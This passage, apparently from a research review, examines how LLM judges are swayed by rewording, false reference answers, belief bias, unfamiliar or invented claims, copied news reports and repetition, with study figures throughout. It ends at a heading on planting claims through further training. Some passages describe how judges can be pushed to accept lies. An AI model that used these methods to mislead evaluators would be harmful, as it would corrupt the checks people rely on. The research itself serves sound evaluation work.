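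Wu and colleagues' experiment comes close to the design needed to answer this question. They took claims from scientific papers and paired each with a table or figure that supports it and with an altered version that refutes it. The same sentence is true in one trial and false in the other, so a judge can't tell which it is from the wording alone. Another model rewrote the claims in several styles, and 11 open models of 2 to 38 billion parameters judged them ten times each.

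Correcting the grammar or improving the fluency of claims had little effect. If these judges had taken smooth wording as a sign of truth, they should have accepted the polished claims more often, whether or not the evidence supported them. This counts only modestly against grading by familiarity, because the judges could see the evidence and Wu and colleagues didn't measure perplexity.

A cautious tone did shift the verdicts. For Qwen3-VL-32B, acceptance rose from 78.2% to 83.1% when the evidence supported the claim, and from 19.8% to 25.9% when it refuted the claim. By the usual signal-detection formulas, d′, which measures how well the model separates supported from refuted claims, barely changed (1.63 to 1.60). The bias measure c fell from 0.04 to −0.16, which means the model became more inclined to accept claims of either kind. Acceptance of refuted claims rose in all 11 models.

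Part of that shift is justified, because "roughly 13%" is easier to support than "13%". The researchers checked one model after removing rewrites with a hedge next to a number or comparison, and most of the shift remained. But annotators found a change of meaning in about a fifth of their judgments on the remaining cautious rewrites. A change in c is evidence about the judge only if the original and reworded claims mean the same thing.

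### Frontier and reasoning judges

No published study appears to have repeated Haller and colleagues' measurement on frontier or reasoning judges, so the direct evidence comes from models of at most 70 billion parameters, all now well behind the best. Related tests suggest that rewording affects newer models less, but still affects them.

Faghih and colleagues found that long step-by-step reasoning made six Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases, although many answers still changed with the wording. This benefit may not extend to typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard errors with its thinking mode on, 1.6 times its loss with thinking off. Both studies tested models that answer questions, not judges.

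*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on paraphrased responses and on exact repeats. On FORTRESS, a set of prompts about security risks, four judges gave the expected grade to 57.5% of the paraphrases and 83.3% of the repeats. On student essays, the figures were 60% for the paraphrases and 37.5% for the repeats, so noise was larger than any effect of wording. Each test had only about ten items, and the judges graded harmfulness and writing quality, not truth.

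## Grading against an answer the judge remembers differently

Besides rewording claims, testers can keep the question the same and give the judge a false reference answer to treat as correct. They then check whether the judge grades by that reference or by what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues, who made the altered goalkeeper answers described earlier, ran this swapped-reference test on thirteen judges.

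### The four pairings

One of their questions asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The dataset's answer is the tiger Shere Khan. The test has four steps:

1. Replace the reference with another answer of the same type, in this case the actor Bing Russell.
2. Write two candidate answers as full sentences, one naming Shere Khan and the other naming Bing Russell.
3. Show the judge each candidate with each reference, in separate runs, and ask whether the candidate is correct.
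4. Score each verdict by whether the candidate matches the reference the judge was given.

| Reference | Candidate | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect |

Let P(a, b) be the share of questions on which the judge gives the expected verdict for reference a and candidate b, each either original (o) or swapped (s). The accuracy under reference a is the average over the two candidates:

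$$\mathrm{ACC}^a = \frac{P(a,o) + P(a,s)}{2}$$

The reference-polarity accuracy gap (RPAG) is the accuracy lost through the swap:

$$\mathrm{RPAG} = \mathrm{ACC}^o - \mathrm{ACC}^s$$

Suppose a judge grades both candidates as expected when the reference is Shere Khan, but rejects both when the reference is Bing Russell. Its accuracy is 2/2 with the original reference and 1/2 with the swapped one, so its RPAG is 0.5, or 50 points.

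With the original reference, the true answer is also the matching answer, so a judge can get every verdict right without reading the reference. The swap pulls truth and matching apart. Four simple grading rules that all score 100% with the original reference then give different results:

| Grading rule | Verdict on "Bing Russell" | Verdict on "Shere Khan" | Accuracy with swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|
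| Follow the reference | accept | reject | 100% |
| Follow memory | reject | accept | 0% |
| Accept only if the answer matches and is true | reject | reject | 50% |
| Accept if the answer matches or is true | accept | accept | 50% |

An accuracy of 50% can therefore come from two opposite rules, or from guessing, and only the separate acceptance rates show which.

### Thirteen judges

Lee and colleagues took about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and 452 from a fourth. NQ-Open has questions people typed into Google, PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame, SciQ has school science questions, and FreshQA includes questions about facts that change. A random swap replaced the reference answer with one of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake a person might make, such as naming the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann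 instead of Gianluigi Buffon. People checked the swaps and the candidate answers.

Behaviour varies most for random swaps on SciQ. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns apply to the swapped reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the matching answer | Accepts the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |
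| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |

(The last column counts every verdict other than "incorrect" as acceptance. For the 30B reasoning model, the published breakdown averages 84.5 rather than 85.2.)

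Lee and colleagues conclude that judges put their parametric knowledge ahead of the reference. That describes Qwen-2.5-72B well, since it accepted the original answer far more often than the one that matched the reference, but it doesn't describe GPT-4o. A judge that relied only on its parametric knowledge would have accepted the original answers, but GPT-4o rejected about 86% of those and 86% of the matching ones. By the earlier formulas, its d′ for following the reference is about zero and its c is about +1.07. It seems to have required an answer to be both true and in agreement with the reference, which no answer could be after the swap. The small Qwen reasoning model did nearly the reverse and accepted most answers that met either condition.

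Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% and GPT-5's from 99.4% to 98.1%. SciQ was the hardest dataset for most judges, and PopQA was usually the easiest. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how firmly models know school science. The swaps may also contribute, because many SciQ answers are common nouns, and swapping one for another can produce a sentence that hardly makes sense.

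Larger models weren't reliably better. For example, Qwen-2.5-32B had a larger gap than Qwen-2.5-7B. At least among the larger models, training a model to reason made more difference than size, as the two versions of Qwen-3-30B show.

### Prompts that help a little

The researchers tried four remedies on GPT-4o. In the direct prompt, they told the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that only the reference counted. In the second, they gave it worked examples with swapped references. In the third, they asked it to reason before giving a verdict, and in the fourth, they took a majority vote over several such answers. The table gives the RPAG in points, with averages over the four datasets.

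| Prompt | SciQ, random swaps | Average, random swaps | Average, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Direct instruction | 34.1 | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning first | 66.2 | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Reasoning first, majority vote | 65.4 | 41.1 | 5.7 |

Having the judge reason before grading reduced the gap for plausible swaps but widened it for random ones on three of the four datasets. GPT-4o's reasoning about Mowgli shows how this can happen. It wrote that the reference was wrong, that the candidate repeated the wrong name, and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate incorrect. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found an explicit override of this kind in all of them. Because they selected only such cases, the 50 explain those errors but don't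 show how common they are.

Prompting a model to reason evidently doesn't replace training it to reason. Writing out its reasoning step by step gives GPT-4o more opportunity to recall the real answer, while GPT-5 and the larger Qwen reasoning model usually recalled it and still graded by the reference answer.

### Stored facts or familiar claims

RPAG alone doesn't distinguish knowledge from familiarity. "Mowgli's main enemy is Shere Khan" is both a fact the judge has stored and a claim that occurs often in its training text. A judge that ignored the reference and accepted every familiar claim would have an RPAG of 100 points, and so would one that graded from stored facts. Lee and colleagues varied the swaps in two other ways that bear on this distinction.

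In the first variation, they asked each judge the questions, kept those where its answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o said "secularism", while the dataset has "separationism". With these references, the gap almost disappeared on NQ-Open. The judges could evidently carry out the procedure, so they didn't fail on other swaps from misunderstanding the task.

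This result is weaker evidence that judges prefer memory to the reference than it first appears. A judge that always put its own belief first would grade well when the reference was its own answer and badly when the reference was the dataset's answer, which contradicts that belief. The gap would then be strongly negative, but it was near zero, so the judges followed both references about equally well. They probably held these beliefs loosely, since the selection favours questions they found hard or that have several acceptable answers. Repeating the test on questions where a judge gives the same wrong answer every time would show how it grades when it holds a firm false belief.

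The second variation used very famous and very obscure names, such as Elizabeth II and Izumi Iimura in the earlier example. The gap between accuracy with the original reference and accuracy with the swapped one was larger with famous names for every judge, on both datasets with enough questions about people. If judges favored familiar names, the gap should have been smaller, because they would accept famous false answers more readily, which would raise accuracy with the swapped reference and lower it with the original. A judge has a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson, including which films he appeared in, and can use it to reject him as the star of *The Elephant Man*. It has less information it could use to reject an obscure person.

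This is evidence that the judge relies on stored facts rather than the familiarity of names, but the judge could still be relying on the familiarity of claims. A model trained on thousands of pages about Johnson that never mention *The Elephant Man* may assign that pairing an especially low probability, and could reject it for that reason alone. Fame is also confounded with absurdity here, because Elizabeth II is an absurd answer to a question about goalkeepers, while an unknown name might belong to a goalkeeper. Using famous goalkeepers, obscure goalkeepers, famous non-players and obscure non-players as the swapped references would separate fame from absurdity.

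On FreshQA, the gap was large for facts that never change and small for facts that change quickly, where a judge's memory is likely to be uncertain. Together with the result for names, this suggests that judges override a reference when they have a confident answer to the question, regardless of how familiar the name is.

### GPT-5.2 and misleading passages

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) seems to contradict GPT-5's good result. It tested what models do when a passage in the prompt contradicts their memory, and a later version added GPT-5.2. The researchers first established what each model believed, counting a belief only if the model kept to it across several phrasings of the question and rejected the alternative. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the belief, a plausible one that contradicted it, or an implausible one. For example, if a model believes that a boulder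 from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones, the largest such gap among six models. But its accuracy fell most in a task that told it to ignore the passage and answer from memory, where it failed by following the passage too much. Its accuracy in that task was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

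So the most dramatic figure doesn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding at all. A judge could follow a reference faithfully and also let a misleading passage talk it out of a fact it knows. The 31-point gap is a real tension, since GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on random swaps in SciQ. The tasks differ in several ways that could account for it:

- Lee and colleagues' judges compared two short answers. Sun and colleagues' models had to work out an answer from a passage, explain it, and choose among four options.
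- Sun and colleagues kept only firm beliefs, so nearly every contradiction was a strong one.
- GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are different models, and how much reasoning a model does before answering can change such results greatly.

The studies do agree that models relied more on memory when the supplied answer was absurd and deferred to it more when it was believable. If the aim is to catch errors, a subtle error in a reference is therefore more dangerous than an obvious one.

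Sun and colleagues also argue that the problem for judges may grow as models get stronger. Their only direct evidence comes from GPT-4o, which graded 50 free-text answers. Its average Cohen's kappa with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. With 50 items, the standard error of kappa is roughly 0.08, so a difference of 0.11 is only suggestive. They didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest the opposite.

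### Attestation and relative frequency

Before anyone swapped references, researchers found similar behaviour in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A judge does this whenever it checks a claim against a source. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified two biases in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B.

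Attestation bias is a model's tendency to judge that a conclusion follows from a premise because the model rates the conclusion as true, whatever the premise is. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas. When researchers replaced the premise with "George Bush resided in Texas", the conclusion was still true but no longer followed. Across many such random premises, models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly judge that a conclusion followed if they had separately labeled it true.

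Names helped trigger this recall. McKenna and colleagues replaced the people and places in each pair of sentences with others of the same type, which leaves the logic unchanged. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of valid inferences with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with famous ones. The other two models also did best with the original names and worst with famous ones. As with the swapped references, famous names made the models less likely to accept a new claim.

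The second bias is toward conclusions that use more common verbs than their premises. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies that whiskey contains alcohol, but not the reverse, and "contains" is the more common expression. When names were replaced by labels such as "location X", the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to affirm a false inference if its conclusion used a more common expression than its premise. Since no stored fact about "location X" could help, this bias is a purer form of familiarity.

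The frequency rule has a sensible basis, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones and a specific statement usually implies a general one. For example, anyone who whispers also talks. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) reports that general verbs were about three times as common on average as the specific verbs beneath them in a dictionary database. Newer models still used the rule. Llama-3-70B, for example, had an AUC of 84 out of 100 on pairs where frequency gave the right answer and 71 on pairs where it gave the wrong one.

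Cheng and colleagues found that extra training on inference examples made this worse. Llama-3-8B improved from 74 to 85 on pairs where frequency predicted the right answer, but only from 62 to 63 on the others. Anyone who looked only at the combined score would have thought the model had learned to reason better. Developers could be misled in the same way if they train judges on ordinary examples and test them on more of the same.

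Attestation bias also persisted in later models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, split a test set by whether the right verdict agreed with the model's opinion of the conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama3-70B scored 82 and 81 when the two agreed and zero when they didn't, on a scale where zero means no better than affirming everything. The split is harsh because, in the second group, the model should reject every conclusion it believes. Scoring zero there shows that belief outweighed the premise, but the premise may still have had some influence.

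Their remedy relied on the bias itself. The model rewrote each premise with about ten other sets of names, chosen so that it considered the new premise true. It then judged each new inference, and the researchers averaged the results. If a premise is true and the inference is valid, the conclusion is also true, so a model that only checks the conclusion will tend to be right. Llama3-70B's score rose from 0 to 24 in the hard group but fell from 81 to 70 in the easy group. Liu and colleagues also report that the method strengthened the frequency bias.

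### Belief bias in reasoning models

Syllogisms allow a cleaner test because a computer can settle their validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the content effect and also looked for its cause inside the models. To find a direction for validity, they took a model's average activations when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average when it judged them invalid. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two unrelated concepts had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

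Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could make it label an invalid argument valid, so the overlap affects verdicts. Models with more overlap also had larger belief effects. This may explain the swapped-reference failures, because a judge's verdict on whether an answer matches the reference may partly reflect whether the answer is true. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap for judgments of matching.

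The apparent strong belief bias of one reasoning model, Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, disappears on closer inspection. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* compares fourteen models on syllogisms where logic and belief agree and syllogisms where they conflict. The average gap between the two was 10.8 points, and four models had a gap of less than two points. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking had a gap of 28 points.

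The unequal numbers of valid and invalid syllogisms explain the accuracy gap. The experiment treated conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" syllogisms were invalid, while 58 of the 78 "conflicting" ones were valid. A model that called everything invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, even if belief had no influence on its answers. The Qwen model accepted only 43% of valid syllogisms and almost no invalid ones. If it accepted them at those rates regardless of belief, the gap would be about 30 points, slightly more than the 28 observed. Most of the 47-point gap for Llama 3.2 3B has the same cause. Using equal numbers of syllogisms for each combination of validity and believability would have prevented this.

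*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of reasoning more clearly, but it has a different flaw. It introduces 5,000 Japanese syllogisms, all valid and all with unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-mini got 99.7% right and GPT-4o 79.5%. GPT-5-nano got 98.8% at its medium reasoning setting but only 69.2% at the lowest, so the same model can look almost unaffected by belief or quite susceptible to it. Qwen3-32B, however, scored above 99% with its thinking mode on or off. Because the right answer is always "yes", a model that accepted everything would score 100%. The results show that some models can accept an unbelievable conclusion, but not that they can also reject a believable one that doesn't follow.

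SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing, used a better set in 2026, when it asked entrants to judge validity without being swayed by content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes 960 syllogisms balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability, with a score that rewards both accuracy and a low content effect. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model. It also reports that the combined score is so sensitive that noise in a small sample can heavily penalize an accurate system. Reporting accuracy and the content effect separately, each with its standard error, avoids that problem.

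### When the reference should win

A natural objection is that a judge should reject a false reference, such as one that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. The earlier checks of fact-checking datasets found that references do contain mistakes, and a judge would be more useful if it detected them instead of copying them.

The objection is valid, but it doesn't justify most of what GPT-4o did. If the judge had been correcting a bad reference, it would have accepted Shere Khan. On SciQ it usually rejected both the true answer and the false one, so a system under evaluation had no way to get credit. The task's ambiguity wasn't the main cause either, because the direct prompt, which specified exactly what to do in case of conflict, removed only about a third of the average gap for random swaps.

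Whether a judge should defer depends on which source is more likely to be wrong. Let e be the share of references that are wrong, and m the share of the judge's own answers that are wrong. If the errors are independent and we ignore cases where both are wrong, the reference is right in this share of the conflicts:

$$\frac{m(1-e)}{m(1-e) + e(1-m)}$$

If 2% of references and 10% of the judge's answers are wrong, the reference is right in 84% of disagreements, and the judge should follow it. If 6.7% of references and only 2% of the judge's answers are wrong, the reference is right in 22% of disagreements, and following it would usually be a mistake. A strong judge grading school science against a carelessly made answer key could well be in the second situation.

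For some kinds of question, though, the judge's memory is no guide to the right answer:

- **Changed facts.** A reference written after the judge's training cutoff may contradict everything the judge has read. The small gap for fast-changing facts is encouraging here. A fact that stood for decades and then changed once is a harder case, because the judge will be confident and out of date.
- **Local rules.** McKenna and colleagues give the example of a company's rulebook. Many employers may allow something that this one forbids, and an answer about this company is correct only if it follows the rulebook.
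- **Fictional and hypothetical settings.** A question about an invented country, or about what would follow if a known fact were different, has a right answer only within its premises.

In these cases, the judge should follow the reference, and a tester should want an RPAG near zero. The same standard applies whenever someone gives a judge source documents or states the safety context of a request.

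For ordinary facts, a tester can avoid the dispute by allowing another verdict, "the reference appears to be wrong". A judge that gives this verdict for Bing Russell has detected and reported the conflict, and the tester can count such verdicts separately from failures to match. The test should also include unaltered references, because a judge that marks every reference as wrong would catch all the false ones.

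## Claims the judge has never seen, and claims planted in its training

When a judge overrides a reference from memory, the tester usually can't tell how the judge acquired that memory. Most of the tests so far rely on estimates of what the judge has read, but a tester can control the judge's exposure to claims instead. The table lists three ways to do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the tester controls | What can still go wrong |
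|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | The claim wasn't in the training data | Guessable outcomes, newer data added late in training, differences in style |
| Invented people and things | Neither the claim nor its subject was there | Telling names, patterns in the facts, real namesakes |
| Further training on chosen documents | How often, and in what form, the judge met the claim | Arguments inside the documents, damage to other knowledge |

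If a judge has never seen a claim and can't work it out from anything else it knows, it can't tell whether the claim is true. Its d′ on such claims should be zero, and a higher value means that the claims were guessable or that something revealed the labels. Researchers can therefore use unseen claims to test what a judge does when it lacks knowledge, and whether a source lets it grade unfamiliar claims as well as familiar ones, but not whether it would recognize a truth unaided.

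### Events after the training cutoff

1. Take the latest cutoff among the judges and collect events from several months after it.
2. Choose details that nobody could have predicted, such as exact figures or a surprise winner, and avoid scheduled events.
3. Make each false claim by changing one detail of a true one, and have the same writer produce both.
4. Turn off web search.
5. Put each claim to the judge as an open question, and drop those it can answer.
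6. Write a matching set about similar events from before the cutoff, to fill the familiar half of the crossed design.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate claims about events after its October 2023 training cutoff. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the researchers compiled the 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. Simulating American adults, GPT-4o-mini rated true claims 0.77 points more believable than false ones on a seven-point scale. The AUC was 0.68 (a d′ of about 0.67).

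Some of this came from general knowledge. The gap was 1.27 points on claims where the model reported knowing something about the topic, and only 0.28 where it reported no reliable factual basis. But when the researchers first briefed the model on common persuasion strategies, and reminded it that persuasive writing isn't necessarily false, the gap on the claims without a factual basis grew by 1.38 points. The briefing contained no facts about the events, so the model must have been using the claims' style. Style cues are useful for spotting machine-written misinformation, which was the purpose of the study, but in a test of familiarity they would leak the answer.

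Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 0.88 points without the briefing and 1.96 with it. When it was told about the strategies but not given the reminder, the gap narrowed to 0.44 because it rated true claims lower. Gemini is the newer model, and its training data may have included some of these events. To address this, the researchers scored each model only on claims for which it reported no factual basis, a method that relies on the model's own report.

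News also tends to be surprising, so the false version of a claim can be more believable than the true one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and made false versions in which the events hadn't happened. The paper's model often favored the false versions before any further training. A better false claim would report something as unexpected as the real event.

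### Invented people

An invented person has no earlier news coverage for the judge to draw on. Metales and Grabenheinrich (*Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, October 2026) invented 120 people and gave each a birthplace, profession, language, musical instrument and sport, drawing each value at random from a list of 12 to 18 options. They kept 400 of the resulting 600 facts as truths and turned the other 200 into lies by replacing their values with wrong ones.

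Drawing values at random removes one clue to the answer, because a Finnish-sounding name then doesn't predict that its owner speaks Finnish. A tester should also search for real people with the same names, use the same sentence patterns for true and false claims, and confirm that judges can't tell the two apart without a source.

The judges in this study decided which claims a second, smaller model would learn. Half of the invented people had a trusted source, which the judge saw along with the claim. The researchers also included false claims about real facts, and "updates", which are real facts whose value had changed in the world of the experiment. Two judges running locally accepted these shares:

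| Claim | phi4 (14B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| True, about an invented person, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True, about an invented person, no source | 0% | 0% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| False, about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Update of a known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Update of a known fact, no source | 4% | 1% |

The prompt alone could have produced the zeros, though they look like a strong preference for familiar claims. It required the judge to act as a strict fact-checker and answer only "True" or "False", so a judge that couldn't tell whether a claim was true had to answer "False". Adding a source almost eliminated the problem for phi4, as we would expect if it rejected unfamiliar claims only because it lacked evidence. Llama 3.2 still rejected a third of the true claims that came with a source. It may have distrusted them or misread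 them, and testing sourced claims about real people, which the study didn't do, would help show which explanation is right.

Contradicting what a judge had learned was a bigger obstacle than being unfamiliar to it. Phi4 was told in the prompt that any source was correct, but it accepted only 30% of sourced updates. Other judges similarly overrode swapped references. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested without the updates, also relied on sources. In each run it approved about 2 of roughly 170 lies and rejected about 198 of roughly 390 truths. The rejected truths were almost exactly the ones that had no source.

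Metales and Grabenheinrich also tested whether token probabilities alone could filter out lies. They measured how much less probable a claimed answer c was than the answer ŷ that the model itself would have given:

$$g(c) = s(c) - s(\hat{y})$$

Here s is the average negative log probability per token. If the model gives a one-token claim a probability of 0.001 and its own answer 0.5, the gap in s is 6.9 − 0.7 = 6.2. The filter held back any claim with a gap of at least 6. For the smallest of three models, it held back 76% of false claims about known facts, 27% of true claims about invented people and 29% of false claims about them. The gap did not distinguish the last two groups (AUC 0.49), which is some reassurance that the claims were constructed well.

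The filter also held back 75% of legitimate updates, nearly the same share as for lies about known facts in the same runs. So it detected contradiction with the model's training, whether or not the claim was true. It may not have detected even that, because the model's confidence in its own answer, which doesn't depend on the claim, separated known-fact lies from new truths equally well (AUC 0.84, against 0.83 for the gap).

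### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar nonsense

Invented statements can also change a model's verdicts on facts it has learned. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tested 21 open models on the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Some of its invented statements are familiar fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom, home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, in the Pacific Ocean. Others are synthetic, such as one locating the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The researchers generated the synthetic names with letter patterns like those of the real or fictional ones.

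They placed 100 invented statements of one kind in the prompt as background, then asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. A "retraction" is a true statement that the model called true without the background but not with it. The retraction rate is the share of retractions among the true statements the model called true without the background.

For cities, the median rate was 0.27 with fictional statements and 0.51 or 0.53 with synthetic ones, depending on which letter patterns the synthetic statements copied. For word definitions, it was 0.34 with fictional statements and 0.49 or 0.67 with synthetic ones. The difference was smaller for drugs. Retracted statements often involved rare concepts (a theme in 15 of the 21 models) or technical terms (a theme in 12).

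Retraction doesn't measure whether a model believes that Norminsk exists. It also doesn't measure how well the model tells true statements from false ones, because the researchers calculated it only on true statements. A model that became warier of everything after reading a page of nonsense would have a high retraction rate, even if it also rejected more falsehoods. Choosing "neither" counts as a retraction too.

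The paper describes the link with familiarity as an association. The researchers couldn't observe what the models had read, and the two kinds of statement differ in other ways. For example, a model can recognize Bikini Bottom as fiction and treat it separately, but it has no such label for Norminsk. The models' internal representations were much steadier than their answers. When the researchers retrained a probe with the invented statements labelled true, less than 8% of the real truths in every domain lost their "true" classification.

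### Copies that look like confirmation

A judge may see a claim about an unknown person in several news reports, many of them copies of one another. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (November 2026) tested whether judges count such copies as separate evidence. They wrote 80 lies about invented people and attributed the reports to invented outlets. The table shows the share of these lies that each judge accepted. Unless otherwise noted, every report came from a different outlet.

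| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three wordings | Three copies, same outlet | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

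Without any report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the lies. The rise in acceptance from one report to three copies is statistically clear for Llama 3.2 and phi4 but not for either Gemini model, though Flash's acceptance rate had little room to rise.

The judges accepted truths about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies, so d′ was close to zero throughout and the copies changed only the acceptance threshold, c. Assuming the rates for truths and lies were identical, three copies lowered c from +1.55 to −0.55 for Llama 3.2 and from +0.81 to −1.28 for phi4, a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations for each.

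Simple familiarity with the text doesn't explain the pattern. If it did, ten copies would persuade more than three, but both local judges accepted fewer lies with ten. Prompt length can't explain this drop in phi4, which still accepted 0.93 of the lies when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Familiarity would also make three copies from one outlet as persuasive as three from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlets.

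Some of this behaviour is reasonable, since a story in three newspapers usually has better support than a story in one. But phi4 and Llama 3.2 were wrong to ignore the note that all the reports came from one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted none of the lies and none of the truths, although it had accepted 64% of the lies when given a single unlabelled report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim rather than a reason to count three reports as one.

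The effect didn't depend on forcing the judge to choose an answer. When phi4 could also reply "Unsure", it still called 33% of the lies true after one report and 96% after three copies. Judges accepted lies less readily when they contradicted known facts, but three copies still raised acceptance of these lies from 0.07 to 0.24 for phi4, from 0.06 to 0.31 for Gemini Flash and from 0.06 to 0.16 for Gemini Pro. Acceptance of legitimate updates rose by similar amounts, so the copies made the judges more accepting of both and no better at telling them apart.

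Copying is common enough for this to matter outside the laboratory. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy from another outlet. They also inserted claims into real articles and tested a filter that showed the judge only one report from each group of detected copies. When phi4 had reworded the copies, the filter reduced the acceptance of lies from 0.67 to 0.14 with phi4 as the judge, and from 0.62 to 0.09 with Llama 3.2. It also reduced the acceptance of truths, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. The filter does not help when two outlets agree on a lie and write separate reports.

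### Repetition within a prompt

Other experiments repeat a statement, with no outlets or evidence, to see whether language models show the illusory truth effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of GPT-3 alongside 1,000 people. Each simulated participant first rated 32 statements, for example on how interesting they were. A second prompt recapped those ratings and asked for new ones, including ratings of truth. Earlier exposure raised the truth rating of a middling statement by 0.54 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for people on a six-point scale. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance didn't rise in either group.

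The effect is much less regular in newer models. In September 2026, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* reused the 100 statements in a simulated social media feed. A model read five sets of four posts, with one statement appearing in every set, and then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

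| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised truth ratings more than any other rating in Gemma. In Qwen it raised importance ratings even more than truth ratings, which suggests that familiarity raises Qwen's ratings in general. Llama's truth ratings rose only slightly, and GPT-5-nano's did not change significantly. The surrounding posts in the feed explained about a quarter of the variation in ratings. All four models are small, so the results are weak evidence about frontier judges.

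These studies repeat statements within a prompt, which limits what they can establish about repetition in training. The earlier copies are still in view when the model gives its rating, so it can treat them as information, for instance as a sign that many people are sharing the post. Copies in training data leave only changed weights, so the judge can't look back to count them or check where they came from. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 on the statements but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school than like the standard psychology experiment. A test of what a judge absorbed in training should nevertheless use that approach.

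### Planting claims through further training

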